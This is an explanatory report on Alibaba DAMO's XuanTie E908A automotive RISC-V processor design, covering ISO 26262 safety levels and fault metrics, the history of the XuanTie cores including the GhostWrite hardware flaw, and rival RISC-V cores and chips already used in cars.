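# Alibaba's XuanTie E908A automotive RISC-V processor and its roadmap for self-driving and robots

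## Background: licensed processor designs, computers in cars and the ISO 26262 safety levels

DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, announced the XuanTie E908A at the RISC-V China Summit in Shenzhen on 19 October 2026. The E908A is a processor design that chipmakers can license for the safety-related computers in cars. At the summit, DAMO also announced plans for the C950A, a faster automotive design intended for self-driving cars and robots. It expects to launch the C950A by the end of 2027, according to TechNode's *Alibaba unveils automotive RISC-V processor IP and roadmap for self-driving and robotics* (2026).

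XuanTie is DAMO's family of processor designs. The E908A follows RISC-V, a free and open instruction set. An instruction set is the list of commands a processor understands, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory, or jumping elsewhere in the program if a result is zero. Because the E908A is only a design, a chipmaker has to combine it with many other components and have the resulting chip manufactured. The chip then usually passes through another company before it goes into a car. DAMO says the design supports ASIL-B and ASIL-D, two of the grades in the car industry's safety standard. The significance of that claim depends on where a processor design sits in the supply chain and on what the standard can establish about a part that isn't yet in a car.

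### From an instruction set to a car

RISC-V is an instruction set, a specification that processors can be designed to follow. RISC-V International, the association that maintains it, lets any company design a RISC-V processor without paying a licence fee or royalty. Most car processors have used proprietary instruction sets, particularly Arm's, for which a company needs the owner's licence to build a compatible processor.

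DAMO designs processors and licenses the designs to chipmakers. Such a design is called processor IP, short for intellectual property. The chipmaker receives a set of files: code that describes the circuit, tests to check it with, manuals and, for a design meant for cars, an analysis of the ways the circuit can fail. It typically pays the designer a fee for the licence and then a royalty on each chip it sells. Commercial RISC-V designs also carry fees, which industry insiders in Gasgoo's *RISC-V, After Entering Vehicles, What Does It Compete On?* (2026) put far below Arm's.

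The chipmaker combines the licensed processor cores with other circuits to make a microcontroller (MCU) or a system on a chip (SoC). An MCU is a small chip with its own memory that controls one function, such as the lights or the brakes. An SoC is much larger and puts processor cores, accelerators, memory control and the connections between them on one piece of silicon. Unless the chipmaker owns a factory, it pays a foundry to manufacture the chips. It often sells them to a parts supplier such as Bosch or Denso. The supplier mounts the chip on a board with a power supply and connectors, adds software and sells the carmaker the finished electronic control unit (ECU), a sealed box that sits, for example, behind the dashboard or next to the brake pump.

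RISC-V is free only in the sense that processor designers pay nothing to use the specification. Part of what a car buyer pays still goes back through each company to the processor designer, since a good processor takes a team of engineers years to develop. Some designers also publish the code for their RISC-V cores for free, but a chipmaker that uses one in a braking system then has to show that the core is safe enough for that use.

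That work may well be the larger expense. In *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026) argue that functional safety is more a certification problem than a processor problem. They say the money goes into analyzing failures, qualifying compilers and other tools, deliberately injecting faults, audits, and repeating much of this after a software update. Their cost model adds up these items but contains no measured prices, so how much an open instruction set saves is still debatable. They do expect savings, because anyone can inspect the specification and companies can share tools and evidence. But they warn that RISC-V also lets designers add their own instructions, and that every addition puts at risk the safety evidence collected for the unmodified core.

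### The computers an E908A might go into

Carmakers long added an electronic control unit (ECU) for each new function, so a car could end up with dozens. They are now moving those functions onto fewer, larger computers, a change that Andreasyan and colleagues link to driver assistance, self-driving and over-the-air software updates. *达摩院发布车规增强处理器玄铁E908A*, a Chinese news item from 钛媒体, lists safety islands, domain control and vehicle gateways as uses for the E908A, all of which involve more work when functions share hardware.

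A safety island is an isolated part of a large chip that monitors the rest and can bring the system to a safe state. It needs little computing power, but it has to keep working when the rest of the chip fails. Automated lane centring is one function it could monitor. In the general design described in a study by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, sensors find the lane markings, and a control module calculates how far the car has strayed from its intended path and requests a certain torque from the steering system. Some designs cap the torque, at 3 newton-metres for instance, so that the driver can overpower it. The control module also watches for faults and moves to a safe state when it detects one. If this function ran on a large SoC, the fast cores would process the camera images. The island, a few simple cores with their own clock and power supply, would check that each steering request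 arrived on time and stayed under the cap. If the requests stopped or became erratic, the island would withdraw the steering request and alert the driver.

A domain controller is one computer that controls a group of related functions. A body domain controller, for example, may run the door locks, windows, wipers and exterior lights. When the owner presses the key, a single program unlocks the doors, unfolds the mirrors and switches on the lights. In earlier cars, several ECUs exchanged messages to do this.

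A vehicle gateway passes messages between the networks in a car and blocks those that aren't allowed to cross. The lane-centring module in NHTSA's study gets the vehicle's speed from the brake and stability controller. If the two are on different networks, the gateway forwards the speed reading, but it blocks a braking command from the entertainment system.

These jobs carry different risks, and a central computer may have to do several at once. Andreasyan and colleagues describe self-driving hardware that combines braking and steering at ASIL-D, perception at ASIL-B, and entertainment with no safety grade.

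### How a hazard gets its grade

The grades come from ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. ISO published the current edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, in 2018. Functional safety concerns the harm a system can do by malfunctioning. The Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) run from A, the least demanding, to D, the most demanding.

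Analysts start from the vehicle, listing hazards as a person in or near it would experience them, such as the airbag firing for no reason or the car steering itself out of its lane. They combine each hazard with a driving situation and rate the combination on three scales. Severity is how badly someone could be hurt, from S1 for light injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal ones. Exposure is how often cars are in that situation, from E1 for very rare to E4 for common. Controllability is how likely the driver or another person is to prevent the harm, from C1, where almost anyone could, to C3, where fewer than nine in ten people could. ISO includes exposure and controllability because a malfunction leads to an accident only if someone is in its way and nobody corrects it in time.

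A table in the standard then converts the three ratings to a level, and the table turns out to be addition. A total of 10, the maximum, gives ASIL-D; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything below 7 is QM, for quality management, which means that ordinary quality control will do. (A zero on any of the scales also means no ASIL.)

Suppose an analyst rates the unexpected loss of lane centring on a motorway. A crash there could kill and people drive on motorways all the time, so the analyst chooses S3 for severity and E4 for exposure. If the driver has both hands on the wheel, the analyst might justify C1 for controllability. The total is 8, which gives ASIL-B. In a self-driving car, nobody is in a position to correct the steering, so controllability becomes C3, the total rises to 10 and the same loss of function is rated ASIL-D. Carmakers have to defend these ratings and may judge them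 differently, but it is hard to dispute that automation raises the grade by removing the driver who could have reacted.

Each hazard with an ASIL gets a safety goal, and the technical requirements derived from that goal inherit its ASIL. ISO gives the example of an airbag, where the hazard is unintended deployment and the goal is for the airbag to deploy only in a crash that requires it. One way to meet this goal is to fit two independent accelerometers, pointing in different directions, and two independent firing circuits, and to deploy the airbag only if both circuits close. Requirements for specific hardware and software, including those for a processor, come at the end of this process.

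An ASIL is mainly a grade of required rigour, not a failure rate. It determines how thoroughly a company must specify, design, review, test and document, and the higher grades also set some numerical targets for hardware. IEC 61508, the more general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 descends, defines its levels in terms of probability. In slides on ISO 26262, the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center lists the standard's separation of a hazard's risk level from the failure rate of components as a strength.

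### Random faults and design faults

The development rigour and the failure metrics address different kinds of fault. A systematic fault is a mistake in the specification, design or manufacturing process, and it is present in every copy of the product. All software bugs are systematic faults, as are design errors in silicon. Texas Instruments' *Types of Faults and Quantitative Random Hardware Failure Metrics* (2020) gives the example of a carmaker that specifies square wheels. Monitoring the car on the road would not help, so the development process has to catch the error beforehand.

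Random hardware faults happen to individual parts, even when the design is flawless. For example, a wire on the chip may wear through after eight years, or radiation may flip a bit in a register. The fault may be permanent or disappear at the next reset. Engineers cannot predict which chip will fail or when, but they can estimate how many will fail in a large fleet. All electronics fail eventually, as Texas Instruments points out, so engineers can only detect random faults and limit their effects.

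Some safety techniques work against one type of fault but do little against the other. Lockstep, which means running two cores on the same instructions and comparing their outputs, catches a bit that flips in one core. It misses a design error present in both, because both produce the same wrong answer. ISO's vocabulary for the standard uses lockstep as an example of a common-mode failure, which escapes detection because both processors fail in exactly the same way. The numerical metrics also exclude systematic faults, so a processor with a serious bug can still have excellent figures.

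ISO 26262 also doesn't cover hazards caused by the limits of a function that is working as designed, which matter a great deal for self-driving. For example, a camera system with no electronic faults can still mistake a white lorry for the sky, whatever ASIL its processor has. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers these hazards, and a third, ISO/SAE 21434, covers cybersecurity.

### Assessment without a car

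An ASIL applies to a safety goal of a vehicle. A processor designer cannot carry out the vehicle's hazard analysis, because the same core may go into a headlight in one car and a steering system in another. The designer instead develops the core as what the standard calls a safety element out of context. This means assuming safety requirements and an environment, building and analysing the core on that basis, and recording the assumptions in a safety manual.

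ISO's vocabulary defines "ASIL capability" as the capability of an element to meet assumed safety requirements with a given ASIL. When a company advertises an "ASIL-D processor", the phrase can properly mean that the processor has this capability for ASIL-D. This does not establish that a chip containing the core is ASIL-D, let alone the car.

The chipmaker has to make the core designer's assumptions true. For example, the designer might assume that a circuit outside the core resets it within ten milliseconds of an error signal, that the external memory corrects its own errors, and that the chip's software runs a software test library (short programs with which a core checks itself for faults) ten times a second. If the library runs only when the driver starts the car, a fault could go unnoticed for a whole journey, and the safety figures in the manual no longer apply, even though the core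 itself is unchanged. The chipmaker can run the library as often as the designer assumed, add some other protection, or redo the analysis.

The chipmaker may not know which ECU its chip will go into either, and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that suppliers have also developed whole ECUs out of context. A carmaker can therefore end up with assumptions that rest on other assumptions, and it has to check that they fit together.

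How well this works depends on people reading each other's documents properly. Writing for Arteris, which licenses designs for the connections inside chips, a member of the ISO 26262 working group complained that the first edition was written as if one organisation would build a chip from scratch. Suppliers of designs fell back on the out-of-context route, with little guidance on what each side needed to tell the other. The 2018 edition added a part on semiconductors. Its guidance on licensed designs includes their safety requirements and how to integrate one whose insides the buyer cannot see, which helps, but the buyer still has to do the checking.

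Certificates under the standard are issued by independent assessors, such as Germany's TÜV organisations, rather than by ISO itself. A certificate can cover either a company's development process, meaning that the company knows how to build something to ASIL-D, or a particular product. A process certificate doesn't show that any particular product meets the standard, and a product certificate for a processor design still depends on the assumptions in the design's manual.

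### The single-point fault metric

The standard requires numerical safety metrics for random hardware faults. Engineers measure failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. To calculate the metrics, they go through the circuit block by block in a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). For each block, they estimate how often it fails and in what ways, decide which of those ways could violate a safety goal, and work out how many of the dangerous faults a safety mechanism would catch.

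Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults in a part that its safety mechanisms detect or control. Engineers can measure it by simulation. Verification Academy's *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* describes a tool that inserts faults into a model of the circuit one at a time and checks whether each one makes a safety-related function fail.

The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of the total failure rate of safety-related hardware that is either harmless or covered by a safety mechanism. As a formula, which *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on software for building safety arguments, also uses:

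SPFM = 1 − (λ_SPF + λ_RF) / λ

Here λ_SPF is the failure rate from single-point faults, which can directly violate a safety goal in a part with no safety mechanism. λ_RF is the rate from residual faults, which get past an existing safety mechanism. λ is the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, including harmless faults. Both the numerator and the denominator exclude circuits unrelated to safety.

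Texas Instruments gives the targets from the hardware part of the 2018 edition as follows. ASIL-A has none.

| Level | SPFM | Latent-fault metric | Hourly failure limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL-B | at least 90% | at least 60% | 100 FIT |
| ASIL-C | at least 97% | at least 80% | 100 FIT |
| ASIL-D | at least 99% | at least 90% | 10 FIT |

The latent-fault metric covers latent faults, which do no harm until a second fault occurs. If the circuit that compares two lockstep cores gets stuck on "equal", the car still drives normally, but the next fault in either core will go undetected. The metric excludes single-point and residual faults and measures the share of the remaining failure rate that does not come from latent faults.

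The hourly limit, formally the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures, caps the absolute rate at which random faults may violate a safety goal. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) gives the same ASIL-D figure as 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which is 10 FIT. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, the calculation is mandatory for ASIL-C and D, although the standard allows another method in its place. Everything that serves the safety goal, including the sensors, wiring, power supply, processor and motor, shares the 10 FIT, so a processor designer can use only part of it.

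These targets may change. On 14 October 2026, five days before DAMO's announcement, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of the next edition of the hardware part. The certification company UL forecast in January 2024 that the new edition would be published in 2027 (*What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*), the year DAMO expects to launch the C950A. The draft exempts systems and components already under development when the new edition is published. That may well include the C950A, although its customers could ask for the newer edition anyway.

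### A worked example

For example, a core's safety-related circuits might have a total failure rate of 100 FIT. Of this, 40 FIT is harmless because those faults cannot affect a safety goal. The other 60 FIT is dangerous. Safety mechanisms with 85% diagnostic coverage catch 51 FIT of it and miss 9. The SPFM is therefore 1 − 9/100, or 91%, which meets the ASIL-B target.

To reach ASIL-D, the core may miss only 1 FIT out of the 60, which requires coverage of about 98.3%. Going from 91% to 99% cuts the rate of undetected dangerous faults ninefold. A million cars that each run for 400 hours a year accumulate 400 million hours, in which this core would have about 24 dangerous faults. At 85% coverage, between three and four of them would go undetected each year, compared with two every five years at 98.3%. Missing 9 FIT would use up nine-tenths of the hourly ASIL-D limit for the entire steering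 or braking function, while missing 1 FIT would use a tenth.

In this example 85% coverage and 91% SPFM describe the same core. They differ because SPFM gives credit for the harmless faults, and with one overall coverage figure the relation is:

SPFM = 1 − (1 − harmless share) × (1 − coverage)

The two numbers coincide only if every fault is dangerous (or if the mechanisms catch everything). Otherwise SPFM is the higher one, and how much higher depends on the analyst's decision about which faults are harmless. The coverage that a core needs shifts accordingly:

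| Share of harmless faults | Coverage for 90% SPFM | Coverage for 97% SPFM | Coverage for 99% SPFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 20% | 87.5% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 40% | 83.3% | 95% | 98.3% |

If 20% of the faults in the core above were harmless instead of 40%, 12 FIT would go undetected at the same 85% coverage. Its SPFM would be 88%, below the ASIL-B threshold, even with the same safety mechanisms. The SPFM can also improve without the chip becoming any safer. Adding 100 FIT of circuitry that counts as safety-related but fails harmlessly to the original core would leave 9 FIT undetected out of 200, for an SPFM of 95.5%. The hourly limit is a useful check on this because all 9 FIT still count towards it, however much harmless hardware is added.

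DAMO has used the 90% figure for both diagnostic coverage and SPFM. In September 2026 Li Weili, one of its processor architects, told an industry conference that ASIL-B calls for 90% diagnostic coverage, according to Gasgoo's *Alibaba DAMO Academy’s Li Weili* (2026). A month later the company said the E908A's SPFM was above 90%, 钛媒体 reported. On a core where 40% of faults are harmless, 90% coverage would give an SPFM of 94%, and an SPFM of 90% would need only 83.3% coverage.

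## 2018 to 2025: XuanTie from its first fast core to a promised automotive one

Alibaba entered processor design by buying C-SKY Microsystems, a Hangzhou firm that had designed small 32-bit processor cores since 2001. It announced the purchase on 20 April 2018 without disclosing the price. C-SKY described itself as the only Chinese company with its own instruction set that sold embedded processors in volume, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba buys Chip Manufacturer C-SKY Microsystems* (2018). Converge Digest's *Alibaba acquires C-SKY Microsystems for embedded IoT CPUs* noted that customers already used the cores in car electronics, among many other products.

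Caixin Global's *Quick Take* (2018) discussed Alibaba's purchase of C-SKY in the context of the US ban on selling American components to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. The ban gave Alibaba a good reason to want its own chip designers, but it can't be the whole explanation. According to Yoshida's *Alibaba Adds Embedded CPU Core Designer* (2018), Alibaba had made a sizable investment in C-SKY well before buying it. Alibaba had also launched DAMO Academy the October before the purchase.

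Around September 2018, Alibaba founded a chip-design business, T-Head, whose new processors used RISC-V instead of C-SKY's own instruction set. *Xuantie-910* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), T-Head's paper on its first fast core, cites RISC-V's open standard and its maturing compilers and Linux support as reasons for the choice. C-SKY was a member of the RISC-V Foundation, and its chief executive, Xiaoning Qi, co-wrote the paper.

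XuanTie has since moved between units of Alibaba. In July 2019 AB Open, a technology news site, described T-Head as a division of DAMO, but a year later Chen and colleagues described it as part of Alibaba Cloud. T-Head was still launching XuanTie cores in November 2022, when Design & Reuse's *平头哥发布RISC-V高能效处理器玄铁C908,打造端云一体生态* (2022) identified Meng Jianyi as its vice president. By February 2025 DAMO was launching them, and iFeng's *阿里达摩院：玄铁芯片出货超60亿颗，首发车规增强芯片E908A* (2026) calls XuanTie DAMO's brand of RISC-V processor designs. Meng, who led the development of XuanTie's first fast core, is now DAMO's chief scientist. Outside researchers often still call the cores T-Head's.

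### The XuanTie 910

T-Head announced the core, the XuanTie 910, in July 2019 and later called it the C910. The name XuanTie refers to a heavy sword of dark iron in Chinese tales. Most RISC-V cores at the time were small and meant for microcontrollers, but the 910 is a 64-bit core that can run Linux.

A processor handles each instruction in steps, such as fetching, decoding and executing it. A pipeline overlaps these steps, so the core can decode one instruction while it executes an earlier one. The 910's pipeline has 12 stages. In a simple core, an instruction that is waiting for a value from memory holds up everything behind it. The 910 avoids this by executing instructions out of order. It decodes three instructions per clock cycle, starts up to eight at once when their inputs are ready, and commits the results in program order. As many as 192 instructions can be in progress. The core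 also predicts which way the program will branch, and correcting a wrong prediction takes at least seven cycles.

A full configuration has 16 cores in four clusters. T-Head advertised 2.5 GHz on a 12-nanometre process, based on simulating the finished layout at a raised voltage. At a lower voltage, the simulated core ran at about 2 GHz. When Chen and colleagues wrote their paper, the only 910s in service were several hundred copies running at 200 MHz in Alibaba's data centres on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. In August 2020, *Hot Chips 2020 Live Blog* (Cutress, 2020) reported that T-Head had scheduled physical chips for that year, with a 1.6 GHz version on an older process in July and the 12-nanometre version in September.

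The published benchmarks are per megahertz or gigahertz, so they measure the design more than the clock speed. The 910 scored 7.1 per megahertz on CoreMark, a small test whose data fits in the core's fast local memory. SiFive's U74, previously the fastest RISC-V core on the market, scored 5.1. The 910 scored 6.11 per gigahertz on SPECint2006, which is harder because its large programs often have to wait for main memory. That was about 10% below the 6.75 of Arm's Cortex-A73 in a Huawei phone chip. T-Head used a newer compiler for its own core than for Arm's, which may have raised the 910's relative score slightly. T-Head's additions to the RISC-V instruction set and its optimised compiler together made the core about 20% faster than it was with the standard instruction set and compiler.

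Even so, a new design team had come close to an established Arm core within two years and was already thinking about cars. In the launch announcement, Meng listed self-driving cars, 5G equipment and edge servers among the uses for the 910. Chen and colleagues named driver assistance as a market for XuanTie cores and said they were working on functional safety.

The E908A arrived seven years after that announcement. Li Weili, the DAMO processor architect, said in September 2026 that safety certification of both a development process and a product generally takes three to five years, Gasgoo reported. That accounts for much of the gap but probably not all of it, and the cores that T-Head launched in the meantime were largely for other markets. The E908A is also not the fast core that Meng originally had in mind, which could do the computing for self-driving. DAMO now assigns that job to the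 planned C950A.

### The C, E and R families

XuanTie's products include C, E and R series. C cores are 64-bit designs that can run Linux, and E cores are 32-bit designs for microcontrollers. R may well stand for real-time, as it does in Arm's Cortex-R family, whose cores must respond within a predictable time. The A at the end of some core names almost certainly stands for automotive, since the R908A, E908A and C950A are all for cars.

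| Core | Type | Pipeline | Maximum speed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E906 | 32-bit | 5 stages | not given | mid-range microcontrollers |
| E907 | 32-bit | 5 stages | 1 GHz | high-end microcontrollers, motor control, navigation |
| C908 | 64-bit | 9 stages, in order | 2 GHz | cameras, video, augmented reality |
| C910 | 64-bit | 12 stages, out of order | 2.5 GHz | edge servers, AI, driver assistance |

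The E907 shows what a microcontroller needs. RISC-V School, a site that offers licences for the core, lists a response time of 20 clock cycles when an outside signal interrupts the program. At the E907's intended speeds of 400 MHz to 1 GHz, that is 20 to 50 billionths of a second. Motor control needs quick responses because the program has to adjust the current many times per turn. The E907 also runs small real-time operating systems such as FreeRTOS and can restrict a program to certain regions of memory. The E906 is similar but has simpler connections to the rest of the chip, and RISC-V School lists its response time as 18 cycles.

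T-Head introduced the C908 in November 2022 to fill the gap between the C910 and the low-cost C906. It starts up to two instructions per cycle in program order, which sacrifices some speed for a smaller, more efficient circuit. Liu (2022) reports in *XuanTie C908* that it uses 52.8 milliwatts per gigahertz on a 12-nanometre process. That is about half the figure Chen and colleagues reported for the C910, though the two may have been measured under different conditions.

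If the E in E908A follows XuanTie's naming pattern, the core is related to the E907, and a core of that size would suit a safety island. The number 908 doesn't by itself make it a version of the C908.

### GhostWrite

In August 2024 researchers at CISPA, a German information security centre, disclosed GhostWrite, a serious flaw in the C910. The later C920 is also affected. Tenable's *CVE-2024-44067* (2024) lists the flaw's severity as 8.4 out of 10.

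Each program on a Linux computer normally uses its own virtual memory addresses. The processor translates these into physical addresses and blocks access to memory that belongs to the operating system or another program. *RISCover* (2025), by Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues, describes eight instructions that skip this translation in the C910's vector unit, the part that performs one operation on many numbers at once. They treat the address as a physical one and write a byte there, regardless of who owns the memory.

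An ordinary program can therefore take over the machine. The researchers overwrote the operating-system routine that returns the current user's number, so that it always returned the administrator's. A standard tool for switching users then gave them full control without a password. The attack took less than a second and worked every time on three boards. A slower version, which took 32 to 94 seconds, could also read any part of the memory. The researchers also used GhostWrite to change the voltage on a board's external pins, which they confirmed with a voltmeter.

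A car's central computer relies on the kind of separation that GhostWrite breaks. If the braking and entertainment software shared a C910, a malicious music app could overwrite the braking program.

The researchers found the flaw by running the same short instruction sequences on processors from different designers and looking for any that behaved differently. In less than a second of testing, they found that one of the faulty instructions, when used on an illegal address, caused the C906 to report an error but not the C910.

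Lockstep would not detect GhostWrite, since two C910s would both write the same byte to the same wrong place. The single-point fault metric (SPFM) would not cover it either, because it is a systematic fault, built into every C910 that has the vector unit.

The same tests found instruction sequences that let an ordinary program freeze a C906 or a C908. In a car, a freeze might be easier to handle than an attack on a C910, which keeps running while under attack. A frozen core stops sending messages, and a safety island can detect that. Michely (2024), in *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU*, adds that the C910's performance counters don't reveal the attack.

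CISPA told T-Head about the flaws in February 2024, and six months later there was still no update to fix them. Intel and AMD can often work around a processor bug by updating the microcode, a layer of instructions inside the chip, but the C910 can't be fixed this way. The workaround is to switch off the whole vector unit, which disables the good vector instructions along with the faulty ones. Linux has done this since version 6.14. Thomas and colleagues found that it slowed memory copying by up to 33% and filling memory with a fixed value by up to 8%. They could not measure the effect on a complete system, because no Linux distribution yet used the vector unit in its kernel and standard libraries. The immediate slowdown was therefore probably small for many users, but they lost a feature that T-Head had promoted as an advantage over Arm for AI work. The same workaround prevents the freeze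 on the C908, where it slowed memory copying by up to 77%, but there is no workaround for the C906.

T-Head had published source code for the C910, but it would not have helped anyone find GhostWrite because it omits the vector unit, whose RISC-V specification wasn't final. Thomas and colleagues ran an established testing tool on the published C906 and C910 code for 14 days, and it found neither GhostWrite nor the sequence that freezes the C906. They attribute such bugs to existing tests that concentrate on official, valid instructions and neglect what a designer has added. This fits Andreasyan and colleagues' warning about custom instructions in safety-related processors.

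Because of GhostWrite, a chipmaker considering the E908A has reason to ask what XuanTie's engineers have changed about how they check their work since 2024, and whether they now test invalid instructions as thoroughly as valid ones. GhostWrite doesn't mean that the E908A has the same flaw. T-Head designed the C910 for general computing, and the E906 and E907 have no comparable vector unit.

### The C930 and the promise of an R908A

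More than a thousand people attended DAMO's XuanTie conference in Beijing on 28 February 2025, according to Laoyaoba (2025). The main product was the C930, which Alibaba described as its first server-grade processor. It scored more than 15 points per gigahertz on SPECint2006, according to XuanTie product information in a newspaper report that SemiWiki reproduced. That is about two and a half times the 910's score on the same benchmark less than six years earlier. DAMO gave no core counts, clock speeds or cache sizes, as Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba launches RISC-V-based XuanTie C930 server CPU* pointed out.

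Tom's Hardware also reported that the C930 chip would ship in March. But EMEA Tribune's *How Alibaba’s new RISC-V chip hits the mark* made clear that the C930 is a design for chipmakers to license, so shipping it means sending them files. Products that use the design can take years to appear. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article noted that T-Head released the C910 in July 2019, but the Lichee Pi 4A, a small computer that uses it, did not reach customers until July 2023. The same delay would put the E908A in products in late 2030, although the wait could be shorter because a microcontroller is simpler to build and a chipmaker may have had the design before the public launch.

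DAMO also announced three future products at the conference: the C908X for AI acceleration, the XL200 for high-speed connections, and the R908A. Silicon UK's *Alibaba To Ship High-Performance RISC-V Chip In March* described the R908A only as for automotive applications, and the news reports gave no launch date or safety level for it.

An automotive 908 appeared in October 2026 as the E908A. It may be the R908A under a new name, a variant of it or a separate design, but the available sources don't say which, and 钛媒体, iFeng and TechNode don't mention the R908A at all. The two names share a number and suffix, and 钛媒体 describes the E908A as a base for real-time computing, as one would expect of an R core. iFeng calls it DAMO's first "automotive-enhanced" product, so the R908A had probably not come out under that description earlier. But iFeng still lists R as a current series, so DAMO hasn't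 simply dropped the letter.

The E908A seems slightly more likely to be the R908A under a new name than a separate 908 core for cars, but that is a guess. If the name changed, DAMO launched the core just under 20 months after promising it, and given Li's figure of three to five years, the safety work must have begun well before the Beijing conference. If the cores are separate, DAMO has yet to deliver the R908A.

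## 2022 to September 2026: other companies' RISC-V cores and chips enter cars

SiFive, a Californian company whose founders helped create RISC-V, already held safety certificates for four automotive cores when DAMO promised the R908A in February 2025. When DAMO launched the E908A in October 2026, cars with RISC-V chips in their headlights had been on the road for ten months. Chipmakers could already license certified designs by then, although most of the RISC-V chips in cars did fairly undemanding jobs.

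### Cores for sale and what their certificates cover

SiFive launched its automotive cores in September 2022. The E6-A is a small 32-bit core for microcontrollers, battery management and safety islands. The 64-bit S7-A is for safety islands in bigger chips and for zone controllers, computers that each control one area of the car. The X280-A is for heavier computing. According to TechInsights' *New SiFive CPUs Hit the Road*, the E6 is unlikely to be the main processor in the large chips that are replacing separate control units, but it can handle safety or security in them. This is similar to one of the uses DAMO intends for the E908A.

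Companies describe such cores as designed for a safety level, ready for it or certified to it. A company can advertise a core as designed for ASIL-B before any outsider has reviewed it. In July 2023, the certification company SGS-TÜV gave an "ASIL-B Ready" certificate to SiFive's E6-AB, the ASIL-B version of the E6-A. SiFive (2023) explained that it had shown SGS-TÜV the core's safety manual and failure analysis as evidence that the design could reach the ASIL-B targets for single-point and latent faults. The certificate concerned random faults and did not establish that SiFive's development process was good enough at preventing design mistakes.

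The full assessment took another year. In July 2024 SiFive (2024) announced ISO 26262 certification for four cores, after the German assessor TÜV SÜD had also audited the development process. The process met ASIL-D for all four, but the E6-AB's protection against random faults stayed at ASIL-B. A chipmaker could not rely on that core alone for an ASIL-D braking function, because too many random faults would go undetected.

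| Core | Type | Intended use | Level for random faults | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiFive E6-AB | 32-bit | real-time control | ASIL-B | "ready" in July 2023 (SGS-TÜV), certified by July 2024 (TÜV SÜD) |
| SiFive E6-AD | 32-bit | driver assistance and other critical functions | ASIL-D | certified by July 2024 (TÜV SÜD) |
| SiFive E6-AS | 32-bit | chips that need either speed or checking | ASIL-D in lockstep | certified by July 2024 (TÜV SÜD) |
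| SiFive S7-AD | 64-bit | zone controllers, safety islands | ASIL-D | certified by July 2024 (TÜV SÜD) |
| SiFive X280-A | 64-bit | main processor of a larger chip | not given | designed for cars, not among the four certified in 2024 |
| ESWIN S500A | 64-bit | cars, network equipment, edge computing | ASIL-B | company's statement, no certifier named |

The E6-AB reaches its ASIL-B figures with hardware alone, so a chipmaker doesn't have to fit a software test library into its program and run it at the right intervals. The E6-AS lets the chipmaker run two cores in lockstep to meet ASIL-D, or run them separately to get more work done.

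The S500A is a core from ESWIN Computing, a Chinese company. ESWIN Computing's *S500A* describes it as meeting "ASIL-B automotive safety certification", which could mean that an assessor has certified the core or only that ESWIN designed it to pass. The company gives no certification date, and it lists error correction for the core's caches as an option. If the safety analysis assumes error correction, a chipmaker that leaves it out to save space would lose some of the protection that the ASIL-B rating relies on. A buyer would want to see the certificate and check which configuration it covers.

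A certificate also saves the chipmaker work. SiFive supplies its certified cores with a safety manual, the failure analysis, an analysis of faults that could make two supposedly independent parts fail at once, and an agreement on which company does which safety task. The chipmaker can use this evidence without auditing SiFive's engineers itself, but it still has to meet the assumptions in the manual.

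In August 2024 SiFive licensed its automotive range to Arkmicro, a Shenzhen company whose existing chips are used by BYD, Chery and SAIC, according to SiFive (2024). This made a certified RISC-V core available in China more than two years before the E908A, but from an American supplier. A Chinese chipmaker worried about losing access to foreign technology may well care as much that DAMO is Chinese as about the technical merits of its core.

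Andes of Taiwan, Nuclei of China and MIPS, which belongs to the American chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries, also compete for this business. Sacra's *Nuclei's ISO 26262 Credibility Advantage* credits Nuclei with early progress on the ISO 26262 safety standard. It argues that such progress can determine which cores a carmaker evaluates, because a chip project needs safety manuals and audit trails before the design is final. MIPS sold processors with its own instruction set for decades before switching to RISC-V. Its first RISC-V core, the P8700, is a fast out-of-order design, and MIPS names cars among its intended markets.

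### RISC-V chips on the road

The clearest example of a RISC-V chip in everyday use is the M100, a microcontroller from Zijing Semiconductor (Cercis in English), which Great Wall Motor incubated. The M100 went into production cars on 18 December 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Cercis Semiconductor Auto-Grade Chip Shipments Top 10 Million, RISC-V Clears Another Hurdle* (2026). It controls headlights, interior mood lighting and the switches around the steering wheel, and a single car can contain up to 17 M100s.

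Zijing ran more than 800 tests on the chip. Mand Optoelectronics, which helped to define the chip, ran over 1,400 more, and there were nine major validations in vehicles. The chip mostly turns lights on and off, so a new processor for steering would probably need even more testing. Zijing holds an ISO 26262 certificate for an ASIL-D development process and another for an ASIL-B product, though it isn't clear whether the second one covers the M100.

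Zijing has shipped more than 10 million automotive chips, but that total covers its whole range, including power and driver chips as well as the M100. Zijing has also presented the M100 as the world's first mass-produced RISC-V car chip, but industry insiders told Gasgoo that several Chinese RISC-V microcontrollers for cars had reached mass production since August 2024, more than a year earlier. The narrower claim that the M100 is China's first automotive microcontroller with an open-source RISC-V core could still be true, since the earlier chips may use closed-source cores.

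Great Wall plans to put the M100 in 2.5 million cars within five years. At the maximum of 17 per car, that would be 42.5 million chips, though the real number will probably be lower. Zijing's next microcontroller, the M200, is meant for harder jobs, including gateways, instrument clusters and shock absorbers. Zijing scheduled the chip's tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, for the last quarter of 2026.

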